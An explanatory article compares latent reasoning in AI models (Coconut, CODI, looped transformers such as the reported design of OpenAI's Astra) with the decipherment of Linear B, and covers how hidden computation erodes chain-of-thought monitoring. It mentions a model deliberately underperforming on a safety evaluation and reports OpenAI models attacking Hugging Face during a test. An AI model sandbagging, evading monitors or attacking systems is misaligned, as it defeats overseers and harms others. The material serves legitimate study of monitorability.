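# Reading latent AI reasoning: lessons from deciphered scripts and from the codes that neural agents invent

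## What is latent reasoning, and why compare it with a lost script?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that an AI language model carries out in vectors of numbers, which it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Most models that work through hard problems still do much of the work in something close to ordinary English, which people can read. A model that reasons latently leaves a record made up of long lists of numbers, for which nobody has a dictionary. Researchers in two older fields have worked with roughly similar records. Archaeologists and linguists have deciphered some of the scripts of vanished civilisations, and computer scientists have tried to work out the codes that neural networks invent when they have to cooperate.

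### From numbers to words

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how this usually works. The model converts each token into a vector, or string of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on these numbers, mixes in information from the other tokens and passes the result to the next layer. The vectors that the network computes along the way are called activations. The final layer's activation for the last token is the hidden state, which holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

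One more operation turns that vector into a word. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the model stores a vector *w*ᵢ. It multiplies the hidden state *h* by *w*ᵢ, number by number, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text.

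Much of the information in the hidden state can be lost when the model picks a token. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 used in many latent-reasoning experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so fewer than 16 bits are enough to identify the one it picks. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the hidden state behind that choice is a list of 768 numbers, though the model may not use all of that capacity. Only the chosen token is fed back into the bottom layer. Later tokens can still draw on the activations of earlier ones, but this information always moves from a lower layer to a higher one, so the top layer's results can return to the bottom only as text.

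### The chain of thought as a window

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the notes a person makes while solving a hard maths problem, because the model does one step, writes down the result, and reads it back to start the next.

A model needs the notes for some problems because it has a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than those layers can perform, the reasoning has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps. While this depth is small, a model cannot do long reasoning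 without some interpretable steps.

Overseers take advantage of this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and written plans so as to stop it before it does harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's Astra model, gives an example of where the text helps, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. An overseer who sees only the actions can hardly tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to do better, but the written reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

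Reading chains of thought has also helped investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a test. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

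The chain of thought can still be incomplete, because a model can leave out things that influenced its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people who rely on it will miss some misbehaviour. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Developers would lose this opportunity most directly by building models that reason latently.

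### Latent tokens: Coconut and CODI

In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta released Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Their change to GPT-2 is easy to state. Where the model would normally convert its hidden state into a word, Coconut skips the conversion and places the hidden state itself at the bottom of the stack, in the slot where the next word's embedding would have gone. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop for models of this family roughly as follows:

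hₜ = F(E(x), e₁ … eₜ)  and  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here *x* is the question, *E(x)* is its embeddings, and *F* is the network, whose output vector is taken at the last position. The function *g* either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation to it. Each *e* is a latent token, a vector used in place of a written word. After a set number of rounds, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

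Latent reasoning is hard to train because nobody can write down a correct latent token for a model to imitate. Hao's team therefore trained the model in stages, starting with problems that came with full written solutions. Suppose a solution runs 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 5 = 17, then 17 × 2 = 34. The model first trains on all three lines. In the next stage, a fixed number of latent tokens replace the first line, and the model still has to write the other two lines and the answer. Later stages remove the remaining lines too, until only latent tokens come between the question and the answer. The training never specifies what a latent token should contain. It scores the model on the text that follows the latent tokens, so it rewards vectors that help produce that text, whether or not they are legible.

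Coconut's results, as reported in Quanta Magazine, were mixed. On one test of logical reasoning, Coconut and a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps both scored 98.8%, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, Coconut scored 97% and the GPT-2 version 77.5%. On elementary maths problems, Coconut did worse, scoring 34% against 43%.

CODI, a 2025 method, reaches the same kind of vector by self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, but in CODI a single network is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it works through a problem with the written reasoning provided. As the student, it gets only the question and processes a few latent tokens before answering. Training pulls the student's activations at the token just before the answer towards the teacher's activations at the same point. The rationale is that whatever the written steps contributed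 to the answer must be present in those activations, so a student that reproduces them must have got the same contribution from its latent tokens.

Aswal and colleagues trained new versions of both kinds of model, based on GPT-2. On elementary maths, CODI scored 41.8%, almost matching the 41.9% of a model that wrote out its reasoning, while Coconut scored 35.7%. On a task of following links through a graph, Coconut did best with 98%, compared with 80% for CODI and 79% for written reasoning. These are small models on narrow tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that latent tokens can work than that they would replace written reasoning in a large model.

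### Recurrent depth

Another way to add hidden computation is to run the model through more layers without adding tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model with eight layers: two lead into a block of four, which can run repeatedly, and two lead out. With *r* passes through the block, the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, so one pass gives 8 layers and 25 passes give 104. Between passes, the block's output goes straight back into the block without becoming a word. Such designs are called "recurrent depth" models or "looped transformers".

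The 3.5-billion-parameter model stops looping when the vectors change little from one pass to the next. According to Quanta Magazine, it made about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, although its builders had not trained it to vary the number of passes in this way. It got about 28% of elementary maths problems right, compared with about 4% for OLMo-7B, a conventional model with twice as many parameters.

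To read a looped model's latent reasoning, a reader would have to interpret the series of intermediate states behind each word, which differs from Coconut's output. The online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that the looping runs along the depth of the network, and no extra hidden state travels from one word to the next. The model still produces a token at the end of each round, and it can still write a chain of thought.

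### Compressed token codes

Reasoning can also become hard to read while remaining a string of discrete symbols. The mild form is shorthand. OpenAI published samples from a test of whether models follow instructions about their own reasoning. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol begins "We need answer only. Need derive somehow". In another, it reduces a physics problem to one line of arithmetic and the letter of the answer. A patient reader can follow both. Reasoning is harder to follow when familiar words no longer have their usual meanings, or when researchers add new symbols to the vocabulary and train the model to use them in place of written steps. These symbols have no meaning until training gives them a use.

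This is the closest thing described so far to an unknown script, because it has a finite set of recurring signs that a reader can count and sort. Latent tokens have no such set. Two of them may be more or less similar, but nothing marks them as instances of the same sign.

### How far this has reached deployed systems

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

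That comes close to an admission, but OpenAI has confirmed little. Hashim observed that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that the company, when asked for more, pointed back to his post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, does not mention recurrence. The system card's discussion of monitoring mentions "architectural changes" but does not describe any. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Astra most likely loops, but only a few times; *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four. Nothing in these reports suggests that it uses Coconut-style latent tokens.

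The same analysis makes the reassuring point that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. But it also quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suspects that the number of loops, though low for now, may be easy to increase. Geiping and colleagues did increase it, training their model with an average of 32 loops and running it with 64. However, the largest looped model in the published literature, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, which suggests that more loops do not always help.

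Pachocki's factor of two is also less reassuring than it sounds. The analysis cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing anything down. If that held, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. But the estimate's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

Later in the autumn it became clear that the trend does not depend on loops. OpenAI had already found in September that Astra, with its written reasoning switched off, could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it had to give a number immediately and so could not include its working in the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined the causes. Some architectural changes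 improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity, which means the base model is better at predicting text, something every developer is trying to achieve. This fits Pachocki's remark in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was weakening for reasons unrelated to architecture.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Security Institute in December, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of the tests used maths problems and allowed no written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

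These tests measure what models can do when they have to work silently, but not how much silent work they do when they are free to write. Some of that work happens within a single pass through the layers, with no vector fed back, so it isn't latent reasoning in the strict sense. An overseer faces much the same practical problem in either case, because the text is missing and only the activations are left to examine.

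### Two bodies of work on reading without a dictionary

A row of latent tokens resembles a tablet in an unknown script. It has an order, some system produced it for a purpose and could use it, and it probably has regularities that an observer could find before knowing what any part of it means. But a script usually records a language that people once spoke, and nothing guarantees that a model's vectors encode anything like a language. The AI researcher also has some advantages over a decipherer. She can run the model again, change one vector and see whether the answer changes, and for Coconut and CODI she has the written solutions used in training.

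Scholars of lost scripts have had the longest time to work out what counts as a reading. Their most instructive case is Linear B, which palace officials in Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece used to keep accounts on clay tablets. Linear B had no parallel text like the Rosetta Stone, which gives the same decree in Egyptian hieroglyphs and Greek, and for half a century after the tablets were found, nobody knew what language they recorded. Alice Kober found regular patterns in how the words changed their endings, and in 1952 Michael Ventris, building partly on her work, showed that the language was an early form of Greek. Scholars pay close attention to anchors, which are outside facts that tie unknown signs to known meanings, such as a place name, a related language or a picture beside the text. The field also has a long record of confident decipherments that turned out to be wrong.

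Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop when researchers train them on a shared task without giving them a language. In a common set-up called the referential game, one network sees a target, such as a picture, and sends a message to another, which has to pick the target from several candidates. Both score only if the choice is right, and over many rounds the messages come to carry information. The researcher knows exactly what the sender saw and what the receiver did next, while students of Linear B could never know this about the people who wrote and read it. The word "neuralese" comes from this field. In 2017 Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein used it for the vector messages of cooperating agents, and proposed translating each message according to what it leads a listener to believe. Writers on AI safety later adopted the word for latent reasoning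 in language models.

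## How was Linear B deciphered?

Ventris, an English architect, deciphered Linear B in June 1952. Until a few weeks earlier, he had expected the language to be something other than Greek. He succeeded without a parallel text because he and others had already worked out how the signs were related to one another, which did not require knowing how any of them sounded.

The fullest first-hand account is *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958), by John Chadwick, the Cambridge philologist who became Ventris's collaborator that July. Chadwick was hardly a neutral witness, but Ventris left good records for others to check. While he worked, he sent other scholars twenty "Work Notes", 176 pages in all, including his wrong turns. The two men's letters also survive in Cambridge, and Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, values them as evidence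 of how the work was done.

### Accounts, numbers and pictures

Arthur Evans, the archaeologist who excavated Knossos in Crete, found the first tablets there in March 1900. They are flat pieces of clay, the smallest little more than an inch across and the largest about ten inches by five. The scribes dried them without baking them, so they could pulp and reuse the clay. Most of the surviving tablets lasted because the fires that burned down the palaces hardened them like pottery.

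Evans saw at once that many of the tablets were accounts. The numerals are decimal and easy to work out, with upright strokes for units, horizontal strokes for tens, circles for hundreds and circles with rays for thousands. On some tablets the last number is the sum of those above it, which confirms the values of the numerals and shows that the word before the last number means something like "total". Kober (1948) pointed out in *The Minoan Scripts* that the same kind of decimal reading could not be proved for an older Cretan script, because nobody had yet found a complete sum in it.

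Picture signs, or ideograms, stand next to the numerals, and many are easy to recognise: a man, a woman, a horse, a chariot, a sword. The remaining signs come in groups of two to eight, separated by small upright strokes, and are evidently words. Readers can work out roughly what some of these words mean from context before anyone can pronounce them. A word followed by the sign for a man and the numeral 1 is probably a name. If the number is larger and the same combination recurs on several tablets, the word is more likely an occupation. In 1927 A. E. Cowley discussed two words that recurred in lists of women and must have meant "boys" and "girls", although he guessed wrong about which was which.

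Kober learned more from the word for "total", which had two forms. The scribes used one form for men and one set of animal signs, and the other for women and a second set. So the language marked gender, and scholars now knew which animal signs stood for males.

### Why a syllabary?

Apart from the ideograms, Linear B has about 89 signs. Chinese, which has a sign for each word, needs thousands, and alphabets rarely need more than about thirty, so 89 suggests a syllabary, a script with one sign per syllable. It also suggests a simple syllabary, in which each sign stands for a vowel (*a*) or a consonant followed by a vowel (*ka*, *ti*). Japanese can be written with 48 such signs, and a script from ancient Cyprus had 54. The inference rests on the reasonable assumption that Linear B worked like one of the known kinds of writing. Chadwick remarks that many would-be decipherers ignored this inference.

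About seven Linear B signs closely resemble signs in the Cypriot syllabary, so they might have stood for the same sounds. Scholars had been able to read the Cypriot script, which usually recorded Greek, since the 1870s, thanks to inscriptions that paired it with Phoenician or with the Greek alphabet. Evans tried the Cypriot values of two signs on a Linear B tablet that listed horses, and beside the heads without manes he read *po-lo*, which resembles *pōlos*, the Greek for "foal". He rejected the reading because he was convinced that the rulers of Knossos had not been Greek.

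Linear B records Greek, but almost everyone before 1952 ruled Greek out, partly because of a reasonable argument in which people wrongly assumed that Linear B had the same spelling rules as the Cypriot script. Greek words very often end in *s*, and Cypriot scribes wrote a final *s* with the sign *se*, whose vowel was silent. Linear B has a sign that looks just like *se*, but it rarely comes at the end of a word, and no other sign is as common there as a sign for final *s* should be in Greek.

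### Bennett's sign list

To count the signs in a script, scholars must know which marks are versions of the same sign. A reader of English recognises the letter *a* in many different hands because she already knows the alphabet and the words. Scholars of Linear B had no such knowledge, and many had to rely on inaccurate copies. Most of the tablets Evans found at Knossos were still unpublished when he died in 1941. Kober argued that the inscribed documents were the only basic facts anyone had about an unknown script, and complained that scholars in general had never had access to them. She had seen about 200 inscriptions before she went to Oxford, and copying most of the rest by hand brought her total to nearly 1,800.

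In 1939 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen dug up a second large group of tablets, about 600, at Pylos in the south-west of mainland Greece. After the war he gave them to Emmett Bennett to edit. Bennett had spent the war working on Japanese ciphers without knowing any Japanese. He compared the variant forms of each sign until he had a list in which only the rarest signs were doubtful. Signs 18 and 19, for instance, occur only a few times and may be variants of 17. Scholars still use numbers based on his classification, so they can write a word as a string such as 08-73-30-12 without assuming what sound each sign stands for.

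Bennett's edition appeared in 1951, and the Knossos tablets were published in 1952. In *Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives*, Ventris and Chadwick (1953) say these two publications finally made systematic study possible.

Reliable sign counts soon helped Ventris identify likely vowels. If English were written in a syllabary, *America* would become *a-me-ri-ka*, with a plain vowel sign at the start, and *banana* would become *ba-na-na*, with none. Every word that begins with a vowel needs a plain vowel sign there, but inside a word such a sign is needed only after another vowel. Signs 08 and 38 were common at the beginnings of words and rare elsewhere, so they were almost certainly vowels, and 61 probably was too. Evans had noticed that many words began with 08 or 61, but his explanation was more complicated. He took 08, a double axe, and 61, which reminded him of a throne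 and sceptre, for silent markers of religious and royal words.

### Kober's triplets

Kober taught classics at Brooklyn College and worked on Linear B in her spare time, eventually filling some 180,000 cards cut from scrap paper. She first asked whether the words changed their endings, while most of her rivals started by choosing a language for the script.

She found words that occurred in three forms, one short and two longer by a single sign. Here are two such sets in the modern numbering:

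| Short form | First longer form | Second longer form |
|---|---|---|
| 08-73-30-12 | 08-73-30-41-36 | 08-73-30-41-57 |
| 26-67-05 | 26-67-37-36 | 26-67-37-57 |

In the first set, 08-73-30 stays the same. The longer forms add 36 or 57, but they also replace 12 with 41, and a Latin example shows why this replacement is the important clue. *Dominus*, "master", has the forms *domini* and *domino*. The stem *domin-* ends in a consonant, but a simple syllabary has no sign for a consonant alone, so a scribe would have to write something like *do-mi-nu*, *do-mi-ni* and *do-mi-no*. The last signs look different but all contain *n*, because each combines the final consonant of the stem with the first vowel of the ending.

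If Linear B worked in this way, 12 and 41 must begin with the same consonant. In the second set, so must 05 and 37. The two sets can also be compared with each other. Signs 12 and 05 occupy the same place in the same form of two similar words, so they probably have the same vowel. So do 41 and 37, which both come just before 36 and 57. The four signs therefore form a square in which each row shares a consonant and each column shares a vowel:

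| | Same vowel | Same vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Same consonant | 41 | 12 |
| Same consonant | 37 | 05 |

This argument doesn't require knowing how any of the signs sounded, but it does assume that the endings worked as they do in Latin. Japanese adds whole syllables to an unchanging noun (*hito-ha*, *hito-no*), so the last sign of the noun would stay the same. The replacement of sign 12 by sign 41 and the variety of ending patterns in the tablets both count against that kind of language.

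Kober thought the three forms were grammatical cases of a noun, but they are the name of a town and the masculine and feminine adjectives made from it, like "Athens" and "Athenian". Her inference about the signs still held, because it depended only on a fixed stem with changing endings. In 1948, two years before she died at 43, she published a small grid of ten signs arranged by shared consonants and vowels.

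### Ventris's grid

Ventris had been interested in the script since he heard Evans lecture in 1936, when he was fourteen. At eighteen he published an article suggesting that the language was related to Etruscan, which people spoke in Italy before Latin replaced it, and he held to that idea for twelve years. In 1950 he sent a questionnaire to a dozen specialists. Kober replied that it was a waste of time. The ten who answered it disagreed about nearly everything, but none seriously considered Greek.

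In his own contribution to the survey, Ventris proposed grouping the signs before giving them sounds, and over the next two years he used several kinds of evidence to link signs. Some links came from variant spellings. For example, a scribe began a name with sign 38 and then changed it to 28, which suggests that the two sounded alike. Other links came from word endings. In August 1951 Ventris listed 159 words from Pylos that seemed to change their endings. One of them ended in sign 10, 42 or 75, depending on its place in the sentence. By Kober's argument, these three signs should share a consonant.

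Gender endings suggested which signs shared a vowel. Words used for men ended in signs 02, 12 or 42, while the corresponding words used for women ended in 60, 31 or 54. If all these pairs worked like Latin *bonus* and *bona*, the masculine and feminine forms of "good", the masculine signs would share one vowel and the feminine signs another.

Any one of these links could be an accident, since two similar words may have nothing to do with each other. Ventris gave more weight to links that recurred in different words, and looked for an arrangement that satisfied as many as possible. By 28 September 1951 he had sorted the signs into five vowel columns and fifteen consonant rows. He revised the grid in November and again in February. A simplified part of the February version looks like this:

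| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel III | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant VI | 37 | 05 | | |
| Consonant VII | 41 | 12 | 55 | 31 |
| Consonant VIII | 30 | 52 | 24 | 06 |
| Consonant IX | 73 | 15 | | 80 |
| Consonant X | | 70 | 44 | |

He also pencilled in some sounds, mostly based on comparisons with Etruscan. He got the four vowels right and somewhat less than half of the consonants. The signs' relative positions in the grid were much more accurate than the sounds. The grid was very useful because a sound could no longer be assigned to one sign alone. Anyone who decided that 06 was *na* would also have to accept an *n* in every sign of its row and an *a* in every sign of its column.

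### The towns of Crete

On June 1, 1952 Ventris circulated his last Work Note, which he called "a frivolous digression". It asked whether the tablets might be in Greek, but he had begun with a different question, about Kober's triplets and similar words. These words headed lists of very varied goods, often appeared in a fixed order, and did not seem to be personal names. Clerks in the Syrian city of Ugarit had listed towns in their accounts at about the same period. Ventris supposed that these words named towns too, and that those found only at Knossos were places in Crete, some of which might have kept their names into classical times.

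Ventris needed a few sounds to start. He took sign 08 to be *a* because it was so common at the beginning of words. He borrowed *na* for 06 and *ti* for 37 from the Cypriot syllabary, where the signs for those syllables looked almost identical. Such resemblances were poor evidence by themselves. Sir John Myres, who edited the Knossos tablets, had proposed Cypriot values for 32 Linear B signs, and only 11 turned out to be right or nearly right. But Ventris could test his borrowed values against the grid, where a wrong one would make a whole row and column wrong.

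If sign 06 is *na*, row VIII has the consonant *n* and column V the vowel *a*. If sign 37 is *ti*, column I has the vowel *i*. Sign 30 is in row VIII and column I, so it must be *ni*, although nobody had guessed its value directly.

Homer mentions a harbour near Knossos called Amnisos. A simple syllabary cannot write *mn* without a vowel in between, so the name should look something like *a-mi-ni-so*, with 08 first and 30 third. Ventris found only one suitable word, 08-73-30-12, the short form in the first of the triplets above. Sign 73 was already in the *i* column, where *mi* belongs. From the name, Ventris then got *m* for row IX, *s* for row VII and *o* for column II.

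Another very common word was 70-52-12. On the grid, 52 was now *no*, 12 was *so*, and 70 was in the *o* column, so the word read *?o-no-so*. The missing consonant had to be *k*, and the word was Knossos. A third word, 69-53-12, read *?-?i-so*. Ventris suggested Tulissos, another Cretan town, but with less confidence because he had not been able to place 69 on the grid.

By this point Ventris had guessed three signs and read three more from the names of Amnisos and Knossos. In the part of the grid shown above, those six signs determine seven others (*ni*, *no*, *to*, *si*, *sa*, *mo* and *ma*), all of which proved correct. The grid did contain mistakes. For example, sign 55 is in the *s* row but turned out to be *nu*.

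### Greek after all

None of this showed that the language was Greek. Most place names in Greece are older than the Greek language there, much as many English rivers have Celtic names. Ventris also read a spice name as something close to *koriandron*, "coriander", but the Greeks had probably borrowed that word too.

The grammar was stronger evidence for Greek. The longer forms of Amnisos now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja* (the *j* is pronounced like English *y*), which match the Greek adjectives *Amnisios* and *Amnisia* if the scribes left out a final *s*. The words for "total" became *to-so* and *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much". Cowley's "boys" and "girls" both began with *ko-*, and the only Greek word for "boy" that fits is *koros*, in the dialect of Athens. Philologists had already worked out by comparing dialects that its older form was *korwos*, with *korwa* for "girl",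 and the tablets had *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*.

To accept *ko-wo*, Ventris had to make the bold assumption that the scribes also omitted *r* before another consonant. He also had to correct his grid, because sign 42 could be *wo* only if it replaced sign 10 in the *o* column. The correction immediately explained the noun endings in 10, 42 and 75 that he had been studying for months. They now read *-e-u*, *-e-wo* and *-e-we*, as expected for an old class of Greek nouns in *-eus*.

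He still warned readers that this line of work might "dissipate itself in absurdities". One obstacle was sign 78, which he had identified as "and" because scribes attached it to the ends of words in lists. The Greek for "and" is *te*, but sign 78 could not be *te*. Philologists believed, however, that this *te* had once begun with a *kw* sound, which survives in Latin *-que*. Linear B turned out to have a series of signs for such sounds, now transcribed with *q*, and sign 78 is *qe*, a much older form of *te*.

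Ventris announced his conclusion in a BBC radio talk on July 1. Chadwick, who was listening, had a clear idea of what Greek from that period should look like. He got the grid, spent four days applying it to the tablets and found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. The two had also independently assigned some of the same values to further signs. Ventris replied that a court might still suspect him of having "pre-cooked the material", but Chadwick thought the agreement could hardly be an accident.

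### The tripod tablet

By November 1952 the two men had written a joint article with values for 65 signs and a set of spelling rules. All their evidence came from texts that Ventris had used to build the system. They had no text that he had not seen, so a sceptic could still suspect that he had shaped the solution to fit the evidence.

Blegen resumed digging at Pylos in 1952 and found a tablet in two pieces, on June 4 and June 10, a few days after Ventris's last Work Note. The tablet stayed locked away, and nobody could read it until it was cleaned the following spring. Blegen then tried Ventris's values on it himself. In May 1953 he sent Ventris a copy and wrote, "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?"

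The tablet, now known as PY Ta 641, is an inventory of vessels. Each entry has a description in syllabic signs, a picture of the vessel and a number:

| Description | Picture and number | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de ai-ke-u ke-re-si-jo we-ke* | tripod, 2 | two tripods of Cretan work (*ai-ke-u* is probably a name) |
| *ti-ri-po e-me po-de o-wo-we* | tripod, 1 | a tripod on one foot, with one handle |
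| *ti-ri-po ke-re-si-jo we-ke*, then three words about damage | tripod, number broken off | a tripod of Cretan work, its legs burnt off |
| *qe-to* | jar, 3 | three jars |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | vessel with four handles, 1 | a larger vessel with four handles |
| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | vessel with three handles, 2 | two larger vessels with three handles |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | vessel with four handles, 1 | a smaller vessel with four handles |
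| *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | vessel with three handles, 1 | a smaller vessel with three handles |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | vessel with no handles, 1 | a smaller vessel without handles |

*Ti-ri-po* is the Greek *tripos* and appears beside pictures of tripods. The words for the handles begin with *qe-to-ro-* ("four"), *ti-ri-* ("three") and *a-n-* ("without"), and each appears beside a picture with that number of handles. The word for "four" starts with *qe*, the sign for "and". Later Greek has a *t* in both words (*te*, *tetra-*) and Latin has *qu* in both (*-que*, *quattuor*), as expected if the sign represented the old *kw* sound.

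The word endings also match the numbers. Early Greek had a special form, the dual, for two of a thing. The scribe wrote *ti-ri-po-de* and *di-pa-e* where the number is 2, and *ti-ri-po* and *di-pa* where it is 1.

Some details fit less well. *Di-pa* must be Homer's *depas*, but it has an *i* where Homer has an *e*, and translators usually render *depas* as "cup". The tripod described as having one foot is drawn with three legs like the others, so the ideograms were standard signs that did not always show an object's condition. Chadwick grants that scholars still disputed parts of the text. These difficulties are small compared with the agreement between the words, the handles and the numbers.

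### Were the spelling rules too loose?

The decipherers' spelling rules left readers to work out much of the pronunciation. The sign *ka* can stand for *ka*, *ga* or *kha*. Its vowel may be long or short, an unwritten *i* may follow the vowel, and the syllable may end in an unwritten *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* or *s*, or in none of these. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 72 possible pronunciations for one sign in the middle of a word, although many would never occur in Greek. The decipherers read *ka-ko* as *khalkos*, "bronze". *Pa-te* can be *patēr*, "father", or *pantes*, "all".

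Bennett had objected to this as soon as he saw the system. He told Ventris in July 1952 that he disliked the "freedom to supply" missing letters, and in October he was still changing his mind from day to day. Arthur Beattie, a classicist in Edinburgh who had once taught Chadwick, made the objection publicly in 1956. He conceded that the tripod tablet had probably convinced more scholars than anything else. But he argued that each sign had so many possible sounds that one could find Greek words almost anywhere, and that these words matched the pictures by chance.

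In a short reply published in 1957, Chadwick rejected the objections and pointed out how quickly and unanimously scholars had accepted the decipherment. Their agreement is weak evidence, since most of them had earlier agreed that the language was not Greek. A better answer is that, although a string of signs can be read as many Greek words, the rules usually allow only one spelling of a given Greek word. *Tripos*, for example, has to be written *ti-ri-po*, because the cluster *tr* needs an extra vowel, which must copy the next one, and the final *s* is dropped.

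The picture of a tripod therefore predicts a particular string of three signs. If the 65 signs in the published table were equally common, a random string would match it about once in 65³ (275,000) tries. Some signs are much more common than others, and Greek has more than one word for a cooking vessel, so a chance match is more likely than that. But the tablet also has the right words for three, four and no handles, each in the right place, and the freedom to add an *r* or an *s* when reading the signs cannot explain that.

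Beattie seems to have recognized that this was strong evidence, because he began to question how the tablet had been found. In 1958 he alleged that Ventris had seen it before he completed the decipherment. Blegen answered that it had been locked away until late July 1952, after the radio talk, and was illegible until 1953. The next year Beattie suggested that Ventris, who had died in a car crash in 1956, had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. Nobody could test this accusation, and few scholars agreed with him. Most English-speaking specialists had accepted the decipherment by 1954, though some German-speaking scholars resisted it until the early 1990s.

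His objection has some force for tablets without helpful pictures, where a reader may have to choose between several Greek words, sometimes from context alone. Even a clear translation can leave a tablet's purpose obscure. One tablet records fourteen women at Pylos, slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold", and nobody knows what the arrangement was.

### What came from outside the tablets

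The early steps needed only general knowledge. Arithmetic works the same way in every language, so scholars could use the sums on the tablets to confirm the numerals. They interpreted the ideograms by recognising pictures such as a horse or a sword. To identify the script as a syllabary, they compared its number of signs with those of other scripts, and Kober's argument drew on how endings behave in languages such as Latin. With this knowledge Ventris could arrange most of the common signs in a grid, but improving the grid could not show him how to pronounce them.

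Ventris needed particular facts about the ancient Aegean to work out the sounds: the shapes and values of a few Cypriot signs, the name of a harbour in Homer and the habits of clerks in Ugarit. Town names were especially useful because they had changed little in more than three thousand years. To work out the meanings, he needed Greek and a great deal of scholarship about it. Classical Greek alone would have left him puzzled by *ko-wo* and *qe*, which made sense because philologists had already reconstructed older forms of the language. Computer programs that have since matched Linear B words to Greek ones were given the Greek at the start.

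Etruscan, which Ventris had expected to find, shows how much that last step matters. Its script is a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars have long been able to pronounce it, and they have thousands of inscriptions. But they have found no language close enough to explain the words, and they still understand only a limited part of what they can read aloud.

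## When does decipherment fail, and how is a reading shown to be right?

Nobody has deciphered an ancient language without an anchor. The usual anchors are a bilingual text or a known related language, according to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026). For Linear B, the related language was classical Greek. But scholars can fail to use an anchor for decades if they misunderstand how the signs work, and a weak anchor can support several incompatible readings.

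### Four scripts and their anchors

| Script | Main anchors | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | Parallel text in Greek; Coptic, a later form of the language | Belief that the signs were purely symbolic | Deciphered from 1822 |
| Ugaritic | Close relatives, including Hebrew and Phoenician | A wholly new set of signs | Deciphered in 1930 |
| Maya | Living Mayan languages; a Spanish priest's list of signs | Scholars took the list for an alphabet | Breakthrough in 1952, general acceptance decades later |
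| Linear A | Sound values taken from Linear B | Unknown language, very little text | Undeciphered |

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in 1799. Scholars could read its Greek text immediately but needed another 23 years to make real progress with the hieroglyphs. Since antiquity, most writers had believed that the signs stood for ideas, not sounds. Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, had read the name of the pharaoh Apries as a sentence about winning the favours of the god Osiris. Even Thomas Young, the English physicist who worked out several of the signs in the name Ptolemy, thought the Egyptians spelled by sound mainly when writing foreign names.

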